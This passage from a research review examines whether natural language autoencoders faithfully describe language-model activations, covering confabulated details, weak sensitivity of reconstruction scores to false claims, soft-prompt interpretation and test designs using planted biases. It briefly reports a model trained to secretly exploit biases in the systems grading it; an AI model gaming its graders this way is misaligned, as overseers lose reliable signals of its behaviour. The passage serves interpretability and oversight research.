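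This is good evidence that the description identified something that influences the model's choice, but weaker evidence about what that something is. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that adding the vector may work like telling the model in a prompt that even numbers are penalized. The model could respond the same way whether the original activation represented a belief, an instruction or a tendency towards a certain answer.

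### The right vector with the wrong description

Šekrst and Geld object more generally that a text can identify an activation without containing any true claim about what the activation does. They imagine a description stating that an activation responds to "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The two words may be enough for the reconstructor to recover the vector. If so, deleting the claim about bad news, or replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would hardly change the score. A false claim lowers the score only if it moves the reconstructed vector away from the target.

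In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested this on a publicly released autoencoder for Qwen2.5 7B. For each of 40 conversations, he passed the verbalizer's description and rival texts through the reconstructor. He then counted how often the description gave a vector closer to the true activation than the rival texts did.

| Rival text | Original description closer (%) |
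|---|---|
| Description of another conversation | 100 (320 of 320) |
| Same description with one claim made false | 60.2 |
| Same description with one word swapped mechanically | 48 to 51 |

When the rival description contains one false claim, the success rate across 35 conversations has a 95% interval of 47% to 73%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. In one case, the rival changed "trademark" to "copyright" in a description about trademark compliance. The reconstruction from the original description already misses the true activation by about 22 degrees, and a single false claim increases that error by only 0.06 degrees on average. Substituting the description of another conversation increases it by 24 degrees.

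The experiment probably somewhat understates the reconstructor's accuracy, because Denamganaï had to assume that the verbalizer's original description was true. When the altered claim was already false, both texts are wrong and there is no right choice. If that happened in four cases out of ten and the reconstructor chose at random in those, a 67% success rate in the other six would produce the same 60% average. The test also covers only claims about the conversation, which anyone can check by reading it, and not claims about the model's plans or beliefs.

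Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a true claim from a description usually harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, so reconstruction slightly favours true claims. But the effect is noisy, and the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that training puts little pressure on the verbalizer to be accurate.

### Details supplied by the verbalizer

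False claims in these descriptions usually fit the subject of the text. For a text about Korean historical records, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' verbalizer named a real chronicle that the text never mentions. Claims about the general theme were correct more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several token positions were more reliable than those that appeared once. The researchers recommend reading the descriptions for themes and confirming anything important by another method.

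A verbalizer is a complete language model, so it can infer details that the activation doesn't contain. Denamganaï cites a study by Li and others, who found that verbalizers' descriptions often reflect their own knowledge instead of the examined model's. The same paper describes an experiment in which Zhang and Turner first trained a verbalizer to make implausible claims. After full training, its autoencoder explained 68% of the variance, almost as much as a standard one at 70%. A judging model rated 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard version. The standard version's low score may be due as much to a strict judge as to the autoencoder.

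In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) reports that ordinary reconstruction training makes descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but also adds unsupported details. Chen proposes Flow-NLA, which rewards a description for the whole range of activations it fits instead of a single best guess. Suppose one description fits activations of −1 and 1 equally often, while another fits 0 in three quarters of cases and −2 or 2, equally often, in the rest. The best guess for both is 0, with an average squared error of 1, so ordinary training gives them the same reward. Chen finds that Flow-NLA keeps the gains in usefulness and limits the growth of unsupported claims in models from three families.

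In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used a judging model to reward true claims about the text and penalize false ones during the last 50 training steps. This made the claims substantially more accurate, but it also made the verbalizer less likely to mention a concept the researchers had injected into the activations. When they used the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

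The best evidence that verbalizers do more than guess comes from Bazzani and Mossing, one of whom also worked on the original autoencoders. They asked Qwen3 8B to estimate the age of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, it was more accurate when given a few descriptions of its own activations than when given the text. The verbalizer never received the text, so the information must have come through the activations. However, Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen3 from the text alone. The descriptions helped a weaker model report what it had picked up from the text, but they didn't reveal anything that couldn't be inferred from the text.

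After the first 100 of 500 training steps, the reconstructions kept improving, but the descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period and the method behind a mathematical answer.

### Vectors that did not come from text

None of the experiments above applied an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder to a soft prompt. The closest evidence comes from vectors made by combining activations. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used word analogies, such as "man is to king as woman is to queen". They subtracted the activation for "man" from the one for "king", added the one for "woman", and checked whether the verbalizer mentioned "queen".

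Across 30,176 such combinations and four models, the target word appeared in 80% to 87% of the descriptions, while the subtracted word almost never did. The added words alone don't explain this, because even when the activation for a word like "woman" never led the verbalizer to mention the target, the combination did so 77% to 82% of the time. So a verbalizer trained only on activations from text can interpret some vectors that almost certainly match no text. But these vectors are simple combinations of familiar activations. The verbalizer may also have inferred the target word itself, since a language model that detects "royal" and "woman" can produce "queen" even if the vector doesn't encode it.

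Soft prompts may be much less like the data these tools were trained on. A sparse autoencoder for Gemma reconstructed the activations of an ordinary soft prompt very badly, and a natural language autoencoder might do no better. Its verbalizer was also first trained to summarize the text before an activation, but the positions of a soft prompt may have no text before them, so it would probably describe text that never existed.

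It might work better to read the activations of the user's question, which comes after the soft prompt. One could run the model on the same question with and without the soft prompt, subtract one set of activations from the other, and give the tool the difference. This would remove most of what the question itself contributes. Blasi Núñez and colleagues did this with pairs of models instead of prompts, and the verbalizer recovered most of the secret words from the differences between Taboo models and their originals. Soft prompts trained inside a sentence might also be easier to read, because the sparse autoencoder rebuilt their activations far better.

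A large reconstruction error would give some warning that the description is bad. If the rebuilt vector is no closer to the original than the average activation is, the description has not identified the vector. But a small error wouldn't show that the description is true, for the reasons Šekrst and Geld give.

### How to check a translation

A sound test starts with soft prompts whose effects the experimenter has planted. Suppose the experimenter trains 40 pairs of prompts to sort film reviews. For one prompt in each pair, every training review that contains a certain word, such as "Tuesday", is labelled "negative", with a different word for each pair. The experimenter confirms that the prompt has this effect by adding the word to new reviews and counting how often the answer changes. Both prompts in a pair are trained for the same task, so a tool that reports only the task can't tell them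 apart.

The tool then describes all 80 prompts, and a judge who doesn't know how they were trained uses the descriptions to pick the biased prompt in each pair. A judge who guessed would get about 20 of the 40 pairs right, and would get 30 or more right only about once in 900 attempts. The planted habits must not appear in the tool's training data. To test for blind spots like the one that Bersia and Gaintseva found, some habits should resemble traits that all the training prompts shared.

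Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a comparable test on a whole model. A version of Claude Haiku 3.5 had been trained on artificial documents about a fictional research paper, which claimed that the systems grading such models' answers have certain biases. The model secretly exploited these biases. Automated investigators using a natural language autoencoder could discover this without access to the training data. But the verbalizer started as a copy of the same model, so it may have drawn on its own memory of the documents as well as on the activations. Soft prompts avoid this problem if the verbalizer starts from the unmodified model, because a planted habit then exists only in the vectors.

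The judge should also receive descriptions of random vectors with the same lengths as the trained ones, and of soft prompts from before training. These show how often the tool reports a habit where there is none. In another control, the judge gets some ordinary replies from the model instead of a description. If the replies are enough to identify the biased prompt, the tool has added nothing. Denamganaï suggests a strict version of this control, in which an experimenter steers the model's activations while the transcript stays the same, so a judge with only the transcript can do no better than chance.

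Finally, a description should let someone predict what the model will do with new inputs. The most useful inputs are those for which the description and a similar alternative lead to different predictions. For example, if one description is that the prompt lowers the scores of reviews containing "Tuesday" and the other is that it lowers the scores of those containing "Thursday", testing a few reviews with each word would show which is right. This would expose the kind of error that barely affects the reconstruction score.

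Current tools have had difficulty with tests of this sort. Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen3 8B answer multiple-choice questions in which a mark pointed to the right option 30 times and then to a wrong one. When the model chose a wrong answer, they removed the mark to find out whether it had caused the mistake. A judge then tried to tell whether the mark was the cause, using only the verbalizer's description. Neither longer training nor the improved method made these judgments more accurate. They also cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and others, in which several tools that read activations, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour.
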